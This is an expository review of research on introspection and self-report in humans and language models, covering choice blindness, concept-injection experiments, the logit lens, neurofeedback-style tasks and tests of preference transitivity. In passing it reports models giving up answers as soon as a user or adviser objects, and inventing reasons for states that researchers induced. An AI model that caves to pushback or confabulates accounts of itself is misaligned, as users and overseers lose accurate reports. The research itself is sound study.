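| Chose a face, then explained a swapped one | 0.38 | 0.55 |

People's preference for the face they had really chosen grew stronger after they explained that choice and weaker after they explained a swapped one, but both effects had disappeared two weeks later among the 25 people who returned. Even on the same day, people on average still preferred the face they had really chosen. The study doesn't show that believing they had chosen a face made people like it more, because they also spent extra time looking at it and finding things to praise, and either could have raised its rating.

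### Essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o with a version of the essay experiments that Carruthers uses to argue against direct access to beliefs. They had the model write a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin, then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the view in the essay, and moved much further when the prompt gave it the illusion of choosing which essay to write. Free choice had a similar effect on the students in those experiments.

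*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* objects that an essay in the conversation affects GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. A positive essay about Putin makes a favourable continuation more likely because any text in the conversation influences what the model writes next, and this effect doesn't require an analogue of a self. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data refute this explanation and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

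The objection explains the basic shift well but the effect of choice less well, since the essay's slant is the same with or without a choice. The critics also point out that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers drastically, and the offer of a choice is one more detail. GPT-4o may also have learned from human writing that people who volunteer an opinion usually hold it. So the results show a humanlike pattern, but not that anything like discomfort produces it.

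### Clinging to one's own answer

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. It is hard to isolate in people, because researchers can't erase someone's memory of a choice and ask again. With a model, they only need to edit the transcript. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked again, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also included advice from a fictitious second language model, along with that model's stated accuracy.

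Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser gave no opinion. Showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information about the city.

Gemma might have been copying the visible answer, so the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It rejected the substituted answer 74.5% of the time, which means its answers still depended on the question. Text in the conversation might also outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights, so they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before.

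The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An answer from a similar model should be about as good a clue as Gemma's own, so the quality of the evidence doesn't explain why Gemma treated the two differently. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the difference to a drive for self-consistency, and cite similar findings in people. A simpler explanation is that in most dialogue, someone who has just said "my answer is b" goes on to defend b, and the model has learned to continue text in the same way. The label would matter under both explanations, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

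Kumaran's models also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, that would take it to about 0.37 and make it switch. Agreement moved it only slightly more than it should have. Seeing its own answer made Gemma less likely to give in, but it still switched 39% of the time when the adviser disagreed, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. The same oversensitivity may help to explain why Wu's models corrected a false account of their choice and then gave up the choice as soon as a user objected to it.

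## Studies that alter an internal state and ask for a report

An outside observer can see a hint, a swapped card or an edited transcript. Researchers can also change a subject's internal state directly, without changing anything an observer can see. The observer then has no basis for guessing what changed, so a subject who reliably reports the change must be using internal information.

### Electrodes in the human brain

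Before or during brain surgery, doctors sometimes stimulate an awake patient's brain with weak electric currents to find out what each area does. In 1998, Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy who laughed when they stimulated a small area of her left frontal lobe. Weak currents made her smile, and stronger ones made her laugh harder. She said she felt amused. When they asked why, she named whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the people standing around.

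The girl was wrong about why she was amused but apparently right that she was amused, as Nichols and Stich's inner monitor theory predicts. However, she may instead have inferred from her own laughter that she was amused, as Bem's theory suggests.

In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients with an electric current. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move a hand or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although sensors recorded no activity in their muscles. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' limbs and mouths move, but they denied having moved. An outside observer would have judged more accurately than the patients whether they had moved.

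These cases are rare. An electrical current also affects so many neurons at once that nobody knows exactly which state it creates, whereas researchers who alter a language model's internal state know every number they have changed.

### How concept injection works

Concept injection means adding a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations without mentioning the concept in the text. The vector is a list of numbers, the same length as the list of activations it is added to. Researchers usually call the vector a "thought" in their prompts, as does Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), but that is a loose name for a direction in activation space.

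To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. He did the same with other words, averaged the results, and subtracted the average:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. He made vectors for 50 random words this way.

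In the test itself, the model reads a prompt that doesn't mention bread. At the same layer, Lindsey replaced each activation *h* with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. He began just before the question and continued while the model wrote its reply. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject thoughts and that some trials are controls without an injection. It then asks whether the model detects a thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

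Another Claude model graded the replies. To score a hit, the model had to reply coherently, say that it detected an injected concept, and only then name the right one. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

The yes-or-no question also matters because Lindsey wants evidence of a second-order representation, a state about another of the model's states. If the prompt only asked "What are you thinking about?", a model could begin "I am thinking about" and then write "bread" because the injection has made that word likely. The answer would be correct, but the model would have registered nothing about itself before writing the word. Lindsey argues that to say "yes", a model must first register in some way that it has an unexpected thought, though he acknowledges that this evidence is indirect.

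### What Claude could detect

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored hits on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. That is a good record, although a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could also produce no false alarms in 100 trials.

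An injection might simply make the model say "yes" more often. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Injecting a concept such as bread might also make the model claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about bread. Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

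Opus 4.1 does much worse if nobody tells it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. But only two of the 50 replies in the injection trials suggested any awareness of the injection.

Even in successful trials, some of the reply may be confabulation. Given a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting and described it as "overly intense". Lindsey could check whether the model had detected the vector and identified its topic, but not whether the thought was intense. He also tried random vectors, which don't stand for anything, at a much higher strength. The model claimed to detect these in 9 of 100 trials and named concepts that followed no discernible pattern.

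### Words put in the model's mouth

In his other main test, Lindsey didn't tell the model about injection. He showed it a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the answer an accident. If he also injected the bread vector into the activations before the answer, the model called the word an accident less often. In one example it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then withdrew the reason as too strange. Like the laughing girl, the model had invented a reason for a state that someone else had caused.

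In the studies that rewrite a model's earlier answers, the model can only judge whether an answer is one it would have given. Here, Lindsey changed that judgement without changing any text, by injecting a vector before the answer. Injecting it after the answer had no similar effect, so the judgement depends on activations from before the answer. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not overwritten what the model read.

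Lindsey suggests that the model consults its earlier intention. It may instead work out how well "bread" fits the preceding text, and the injected vector may make it fit better. He treats these as two ends of a spectrum, and the experiment doesn't show where the model falls between them. Injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, and it had no effect here at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. The model therefore probably uses a different mechanism in this test than when someone asks it to look for a thought.

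### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted detection and naming together. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) scored them separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but named the concept correctly in at most 13.9% at any layer. Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7% and named up to 12.9%. These figures leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often cause. Neither model claimed a detection in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

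"Apple" was both models' most common wrong answer, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses might be near misses, such as "water" for "oceans".

The correct answers are also weak evidence that models know what the injection was about. A bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" in any context, so a model could notice that something is unusual, start guessing, and end up at "bread" because the vector is still pushing it there. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in three ways:

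- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when they had injected at later layers.
- They measured how soon the guess appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, whereas correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.
- They replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the concept. For Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

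These results are strong evidence that detection and naming are separate processes, and that naming relies on something other than detection. They don't show that detection is introspective. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where it reported injections in itself clearly more often, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that setting, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain everything, but it may explain much of the 53.9%.

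### Signals that never reach the answer

When a model denies detecting an injection, its activations may still contain a trace of it. Researchers look for such traces with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the conversion of activations into word probabilities, to activations from earlier layers. This roughly shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the models answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its value without an injection. The late layers then lowered it.

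In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after injecting a concept only into an earlier part of the conversation. By default, the model reported 0.3% of the injections. When the prompt gave accurate information about introspection in AI, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

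The prompt also helped the model identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the right concept, up from 0.61. That is about a third of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits that perfect answers would carry. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this to rule out generic noise, since noise wouldn't favour the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may make the injected concept more probable later in the conversation without the model recognising anything about its state.

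*Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a post about the same experiments, reports similar shifts from prompts that were vague, described the mechanism incorrectly, or used poetic language about resonance and echoes. The prompts may just have made the model less inclined to deny that it could notice anything, rather than telling it where to look.

Work on the circuit behind these reports supports that explanation. In *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, Macar and Yang describe some features in later layers as "gates" that promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates features called "evidence carriers" in the layers soon after it. These suppress the gates, so the model can report a detection.

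The researchers also removed the direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts it was not trained on, with no extra false alarms. The tendency to deny detecting anything therefore seems to hide much of what these models can detect. This is a reason to distrust a model's "no", just as widened pupils are a reason not to assume that every unreported swap went unnoticed.

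Macar and Yang attribute the ability to detect injections to post-training. Similarly, Lindsey found that the models he tested before post-training had high false-alarm rates and did no better overall than chance. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect this: a system gains little from introspection when its task is to predict text that other people wrote. A reader replies that learning to imitate people who introspect is training in acting, but allows that actual introspection might be the easiest way to imitate them if a model already worked much like a human mind.

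### A general push towards "yes"

The default "No" also makes it difficult to control for a tendency to say "yes". *Introspection or entropy* reports that injections raised the model's score for "yes" on questions unrelated to introspection, such as "Is the Earth flat?" The effect is easy to miss because the model converts scores into probabilities, and the same change in score can change the probability a little or a lot.

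Suppose an injection adds 3 points to the score for "yes" on every question. If the model starts with a 0.1% chance of saying that the Earth is flat, the chance rises to about 2%, which is easy to overlook. If it starts with a 27% chance of saying that it detects a thought, the chance rises to about 88%. A researcher who compared only the answers would conclude that the injection specifically affected the question about thoughts. Counting false alarms on trials without an injection can't reveal the problem, because nothing raises the score for "yes" on those trials.

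A general push towards "yes" explains more of the evidence in some models than in others. In the small Llama-3.1-8B, it accounts for all of the apparent success. In the much larger models that Lederman and Mahowald studied, injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on simple questions with obvious answers. The problem in those models came from questions that resembled the real one, such as the one about having hands.

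Asking *where* the injection was avoids the problem, because a bias towards answering "yes" doesn't favour any one location. Researchers injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which sentence they had altered. The model did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, but only when they injected the vector at an early layer. So even a small model can use information about an injection that isn't in the text. This doesn't show that the model represents its own state, because it could be picking the sentence that stands out, much as it could pick one in capital letters.

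### Tasks modelled on neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people watch a live readout of their own brain activity and learn to control it. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their prompts contained sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels. The label depended on how far the model's activations pointed in a chosen direction when it processed the sentence. After seeing enough examples, the models could predict the labels of new sentences, so they appeared to be reading their own activations.

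Models may be able to predict labels derived from their own activations without introspecting. In one version of the task, the labels came from the direction along which the model's activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations of the words before the network's first layer, and it predicted these labels at least as well as the models did. In another version, the direction came from a detector of ethical violations. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels used to train the detector, its direction no longer tracked ethics, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always giving the more common label, so they had probably been sorting the sentences by meaning.

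A related test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the same problem. They gave models false statements, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the activations expressed each competing answer. The models then predicted which of three levels each measurement fell into. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%.

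These controls don't show that models lack privileged access. The scrambled-direction control is a very demanding test, because nobody expects a person to be able to report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons.

Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could partly control the labelled activity on request. Singh and colleagues reply that a model can do this by controlling the meaning of what it writes. That explanation works less well for a test in which Lindsey fixed the text. He told models to copy out an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. Their activations pointed more towards aquariums under the first instruction, but did so slightly even under the second. The models made no report, so the test shows only that instructions can change a model's internal state without changing its output.

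### Why noticing an anomaly isn't representing one's own state

Concept injection avoids the problem of clues in the text, and Singh and colleagues accept that it meets their first condition, privileged access. Their second condition is that the report must come from a second-order representation.

A toy model shows the difference. Suppose its activations are (1, 2, 2). Their length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 3. A researcher adds (0, 4, 0), which gives (1, 6, 2) and a length of about 6.4. If the model has a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length is above 5, it will print a sentence that is true, that the alteration caused, and that nobody could have worked out from the text.

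But the rule only measures length. If an odd prompt produced long activations by itself, the rule would report an alteration that never happened. If the researcher added (1, −1, 0), the result would be (2, 1, 2), which has a length of exactly 3, and the rule would miss the alteration. Nothing in the model represents the activations *as* activations, or as altered. Singh and colleagues compare this kind of detector to a metal strip that bends with the temperature but doesn't represent it unless something uses the strip for that purpose. It also isn't enough for the report to depend on activations, since everything a model does depends on them, including judging whether a film review is positive.

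In Lindsey's test, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt alone makes the state unusual, for example by telling the model that it is obsessed with football. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and none of the ordinary ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some detections, also mistook many of the prompt-only trials for injections.

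The 48.5% figure is less damaging than it looks because the prompt tells the model to mention football in every reply, and of the two available answers, only claiming an injection gives it an opening to name a topic. Lindsey removed this incentive by letting his model talk about a concept of its choice.

A version with a third answer, "prompt manipulation", is fairer because it invites the model to name the topic for both kinds of manipulation. The models still couldn't reliably distinguish the two. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B identified real injections correctly 40.2% of the time and called them prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time. It recognised only 27.7% of the prompt-only trials and called most of the rest ordinary. A model can recognise those trials without introspection by reading the sentences about football in the prompt. A model that fails to do so may not have understood the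 task, in which case its answers provide little evidence about its access to its own activations.

Singh and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that success in a test with only two kinds of trial can't show that a model detects interventions specifically. This objection doesn't affect that conclusion. They add that even success in their own three-way test wouldn't prove a second-order representation, because a model could learn a separate signature for each kind of trial. High accuracy wouldn't prove it either. They cite Rivera and Africa, who trained a Qwen model to detect 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, but the training may only have taught the model a better version of the length rule.

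They suggest what stronger evidence would look like. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should also use it for something besides answering the question, such as giving more cautious answers while its processing is disturbed. Researchers should be able to separate it from simpler cues, for example by testing injections that leave the length of the activations unchanged. Macar and Yang's circuit is a start because it shows how the detection works, but a mechanism in which evidence switches off a default "No" could be an elaborate form of the length rule.

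### A year of replications

| Study and model | Injections detected | Concept identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, counting only those also named | The same 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen 32B | 0.3%; 39.9% with an informative prompt | 1.05 of 3.17 bits with that prompt | 0.6 points higher with that prompt |
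| Macar and Yang, refusal direction removed | 63.8%, up from 10.8% | – | 7.3%, up from 0% |
| Singh and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | 10.9% | – | 0% on ordinary trials; 48.5% on prompt-only trials |

Claude's 20% should be compared with the naming figures in the next two rows, not the detection figures. Compared this way, Claude did better than the open models, but not by much.

The open models' figures for naming the concept may also be too high. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* required the model to detect the injection and name the concept in the same reply, and got a null result with the same Llama model Lederman and Mahowald used. The studies may have used different settings, but grading could also have contributed to the difference. Lederman and Mahowald told their grader to be extremely lenient about what counted as the right concept, and say it was sometimes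 too lenient.

As the post argues in defence of the strict criterion, a general push towards "yes" can't produce the right name. But the injected vector also makes the name of its concept more likely. Requiring both the claim and the name therefore doesn't fully rule out what Morris and Plunkett call "causal bypassing", in which an intervention produces an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report describes. Here, a push towards "yes" could produce the claim and a push towards "bread" could produce the name.

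On 4 December 2026, Shiller published a review that reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how far a model's answers depend on its trained habit of denying that an AI has mental states, and whether simpler explanations could account for the results without introspection. He concludes that simpler explanations account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it, although nothing is yet definitive.

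Defenders can reply that Shiller couldn't test the most plausible candidates for introspection. Injecting anything into a model's activations requires access to its weights, so Shiller, like Singh and colleagues, had to use open models. He accepts this limitation but thinks researchers at companies with closed models now have the burden of proving that their models are different.

That seems fair, because the reply works only if Claude differs from open models in the relevant way, and general capability is a poor guide to that. Apart from Opus 4 and 4.1, Lindsey found no strong link between a Claude model's capability and how well it detected injections, and changing the post-training of the same underlying model changed the results considerably. The tests that caused trouble for the open models, such as the prompt-only trials and the question about having hands, need only new prompts, so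 Anthropic could run them on Claude with its existing equipment.

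## Studies that repeat pairwise choices and look for cycles

A subject can accurately report a preference only if they have one. Suppose a traveller prefers a room by the sea to one in town, a room in town to one in the hills, and a room in the hills to one by the sea. Whichever room they name as their favourite, they would swap it for another. Researchers can find such cycles by offering options in pairs and checking whether the choices form a consistent ranking, without asking for a report.

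Choices are consistent if they satisfy transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Options that form a cycle can't be ranked or scored, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Someone with cyclic preferences can also lose money. If a traveller prefers town to the hills, the sea to town, and the hills to the sea, a hotel could charge them a small fee for each move until they were back in their original room with less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

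### From preferences to rates

One round of choices is a poor test of transitivity because people who face the same pair twice often choose differently. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) therefore defined a person as preferring A to B if they choose A more than half the time. If p(AB) is the rate at which a person chooses A over B, weak stochastic transitivity requires that p(AC) be at least 1/2 whenever p(AB) and p(BC) are both at least 1/2.

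The single-scale noise model implies a stricter condition. In this model each option has one fixed score, and choices vary only through independent random noise. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so equally large noise should overturn it less often than either of them. This gives strong stochastic transitivity:

if p(AB) ≥ 1/2 and p(BC) ≥ 1/2, then p(AC) ≥ max(p(AB), p(BC))

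Suppose a subject chooses A over B at a rate of 0.7, B over C at 0.6, and A over C at 0.55. These rates contain no cycle, since the subject chooses A over C more than half the time. But a single scale requires the rate for A over C to be at least 0.7, so 0.55 falls short by 0.15.

Subjects may also change their minds. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who meets a student at the alumni center (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C), whichever is closest to where she taught that day. By distance, she ranks them ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. So she prefers A to B on Mondays and Fridays, B to C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C to A on Wednesdays and Fridays. Each preference holds on two of the three days, so her combined choices form a cycle even though her ranking is consistent every day. Condorcet described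 the same paradox in voting in 1785.

A mixture of consistent orderings can't produce just any rates, however. If 90% of the orderings put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% must do both, and all of those put A above C. In general, any mixture must obey the triangle inequality:

p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) ≤ 1

The professor's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. If A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A at a rate of 0.9 each, p(AC) is 0.1 and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so no mixture could produce this cycle. Rates can also break the inequality without forming a cycle. If p(AB) and p(BC) are 0.9 and p(AC) is 0.7, the sum is 1.1. With up to five options, some mixture can produce any set of rates that satisfies every triangle inequality, but with more options the rates have to meet further conditions.

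### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to make people choose in a cycle. Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. From gamble *a* to gamble *e*, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in equal steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. People might compare neighbouring gambles by prize, because their discs look almost the same, but compare *a* and *e* by the chance of winning, because those discs clearly differ.

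Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight whose first choices hinted at this pattern, and had each choose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but *a* over *e* only 15%. The screening was fair because Tversky wanted to know whether cycles can be produced reliably, but it means that six in eight is not an estimate of how common they are.

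Afterwards, the students said they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. One explained that he went by the prize when two gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart. Tversky considered this a good description of the student's choices. Asked whether this method might lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." He had described his method accurately without seeing that it could make his choices intransitive.

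Regenwetter and colleagues object that a student whose ranking changed from trial to trial could produce the same majorities. The student described above does break the triangle inequality, since the rates for *a*, *c* and *e* give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But each rate comes from only 20 choices, and chance alone could easily produce an excess of that size. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and found no statistically significant violations.

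Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 sets of group data from other studies. Twelve fell outside the limits for a mixture of rankings. Four of these did so significantly, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce. The published evidence for intransitivity was therefore weak, but we can infer little about individuals from this result, because different people usually have different rankings and a mixture is the natural description of a group.

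Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argues that even one person's choice rates aren't enough to tell whether their preferences are transitive. Suppose someone makes all three choices in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the exact reverse. Then p(AB) and p(BC) are 0.66 and p(AC) is 0.34, so p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) is 0.98 and the person passes the test, although every round was a cycle. Researchers can detect this only by checking which choices occurred together, and the surviving records of Tversky's experiment don't include that information.

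Birnbaum prefers a model in which a person has fixed preferences during each round and makes occasional errors. Showing each pair twice per round lets researchers estimate the error rate. Someone who errs with probability *e* will contradict themselves with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so contradictions in 18% of rounds imply an error rate of 10%. Researchers can then estimate how many rounds came from a true cycle without assuming that there were none. Even so, Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming".

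*Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not reproduce his pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and found that many individuals did violate weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. People who switch between rankings, each consistent in itself, could also produce such violations, as the professor's timetable shows. However, a mixture of rankings gives no reason to expect cycles in one direction rather than the other, whereas comparing gambles one attribute at a time does.

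### Position and label effects in models

Researchers can put the same pair to a language model thousands of times, but its answers may depend on where an option appears or which letter it carries. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this by offering 12 models two identical investment portfolios, labelled A and B. An unbiased model would give each label half the probability, but GPT-4o gave one label more than 99% on average. Six of the seven open models favoured the option that came first.

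A model that always picks the first option can look transitive. If the researcher puts A before B, B before C, and A before C, the model will choose A over B, B over C, and A over C. Reversing the order within every pair then reverses its ranking, whereas a ranking based on the options themselves would stay the same. This test doesn't expose every artefact, because a model that always chose the longer description would give the same transitive ranking in both orders.

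Asking in both orders also makes it possible to correct for a bias toward the first option. Suppose a model favours portfolio X by 1 point on its internal scale, and favours whichever option comes first by 3. X leads by 4 points when it comes first, and the other portfolio leads by 2 when X comes second. Half the difference between 4 and 2 is 1, which is the preference for X. This works only if the bias adds the same amount in both orders. Buchanan and Foster think the bias is harmless in their task, because it decides the choice only when the portfolios are identical or nearly identical.

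In the usual format, the first option is also labeled "A", so reversing the order of the answers can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects in 20 models that are now obsolete. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-30B's score on an exam from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

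They measured the bias by how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation across the four letters was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be "C", only reduced it to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its answer reduced it to 1.0. So GPT-3.5 mostly favoured particular letters rather than positions. Several other models still had a strong position bias without letters. Telling GPT-3.5 to consider the options without bias did not reduce its bias.

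Position may matter more in newer models. Buchanan and Foster tried random labels in place of "A" and "B" and found no meaningful difference.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, provide some evidence about how an option's letter could affect a model's answer. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, during questions with four options. Just after the last option, the classifiers could predict which option the model would choose, but they could predict its letter only shortly before the answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the early signal still tracked the chosen option's place in the list, while the late signal tracked its new letter.

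A preference for certain letters could therefore enter after the model has settled on an option, when it converts that option to a letter. The answer would then differ from the model's choice. A preference for the option listed first would more likely affect the choice itself. Both are only hypotheses, because Wong and colleagues didn't measure either bias.

### Fitting one scale to a model's choices

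Despite these effects, one scale can describe many of a model's choices well. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a Thurstone model to their choices, which gives each option a score on a single scale, plus normally distributed noise. They found that more capable models chose more coherently, and concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

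Buchanan and Foster's results fit this picture in part. After they corrected for position, between 86% and 100% of the triples they tested were transitive, depending on the model. In the open models, a formula with one risk parameter explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the internal scores:

value = expected return − β × (risk² + expected return²)

Risk here is the standard deviation of the return. β was positive for all 12 models, which means they were risk-averse. But the portfolios differed in only two numbers, and almost any simple rule for combining two numbers gives transitive choices.

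The strength of the preferences also depended on how the researchers presented the options. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, in some models by a lot. If each portfolio had a fixed score, adding a third would not change those odds. The models' ranking of the portfolios was much more stable than the strength of their preferences.

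### Several orderings instead of one

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the single-scale noise model directly. They asked seven open models which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

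For each model and task, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by how often they won, took every set of three, and averaged the shortfalls from strong stochastic transitivity. Even a chooser with a single scale will show some shortfall by chance. To account for this, the researchers fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in the ranking grows, simulated 1,000 data sets from it, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the models'. The models' shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

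Pooling different prompts could produce such cycles even if the model had a consistent ranking under each prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, and the excess was significant every time. But its size varied greatly, and in a typical combination it was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this much data, a test can reject a single scale even when that scale is nearly right.

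These figures also only partly support the claim that coherence rises with capability. Qwen 3.6 35B had a smaller excess than the older Qwen 2.5 14B on populations (0.0002 against 0.030) and jokes (0.017 against 0.038), but a larger one on the Moral Machine (0.086 against 0.039). On populations, a model can become more consistent just by learning the facts, even if it has no preferences.

The controls for labels are weaker. Chawla and colleagues gave the options random letters but did not repeat the test with fixed letters. According to their published procedure, they drew two letters for each pair and kept them for every question about that pair. A model that prefers "K" to "T" would then favour whichever item was labelled K. Across 1,225 pairs, many small biases like this could create shortfalls that changing the prompt would not remove. Drawing new letters for each question would largely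 solve this problem.

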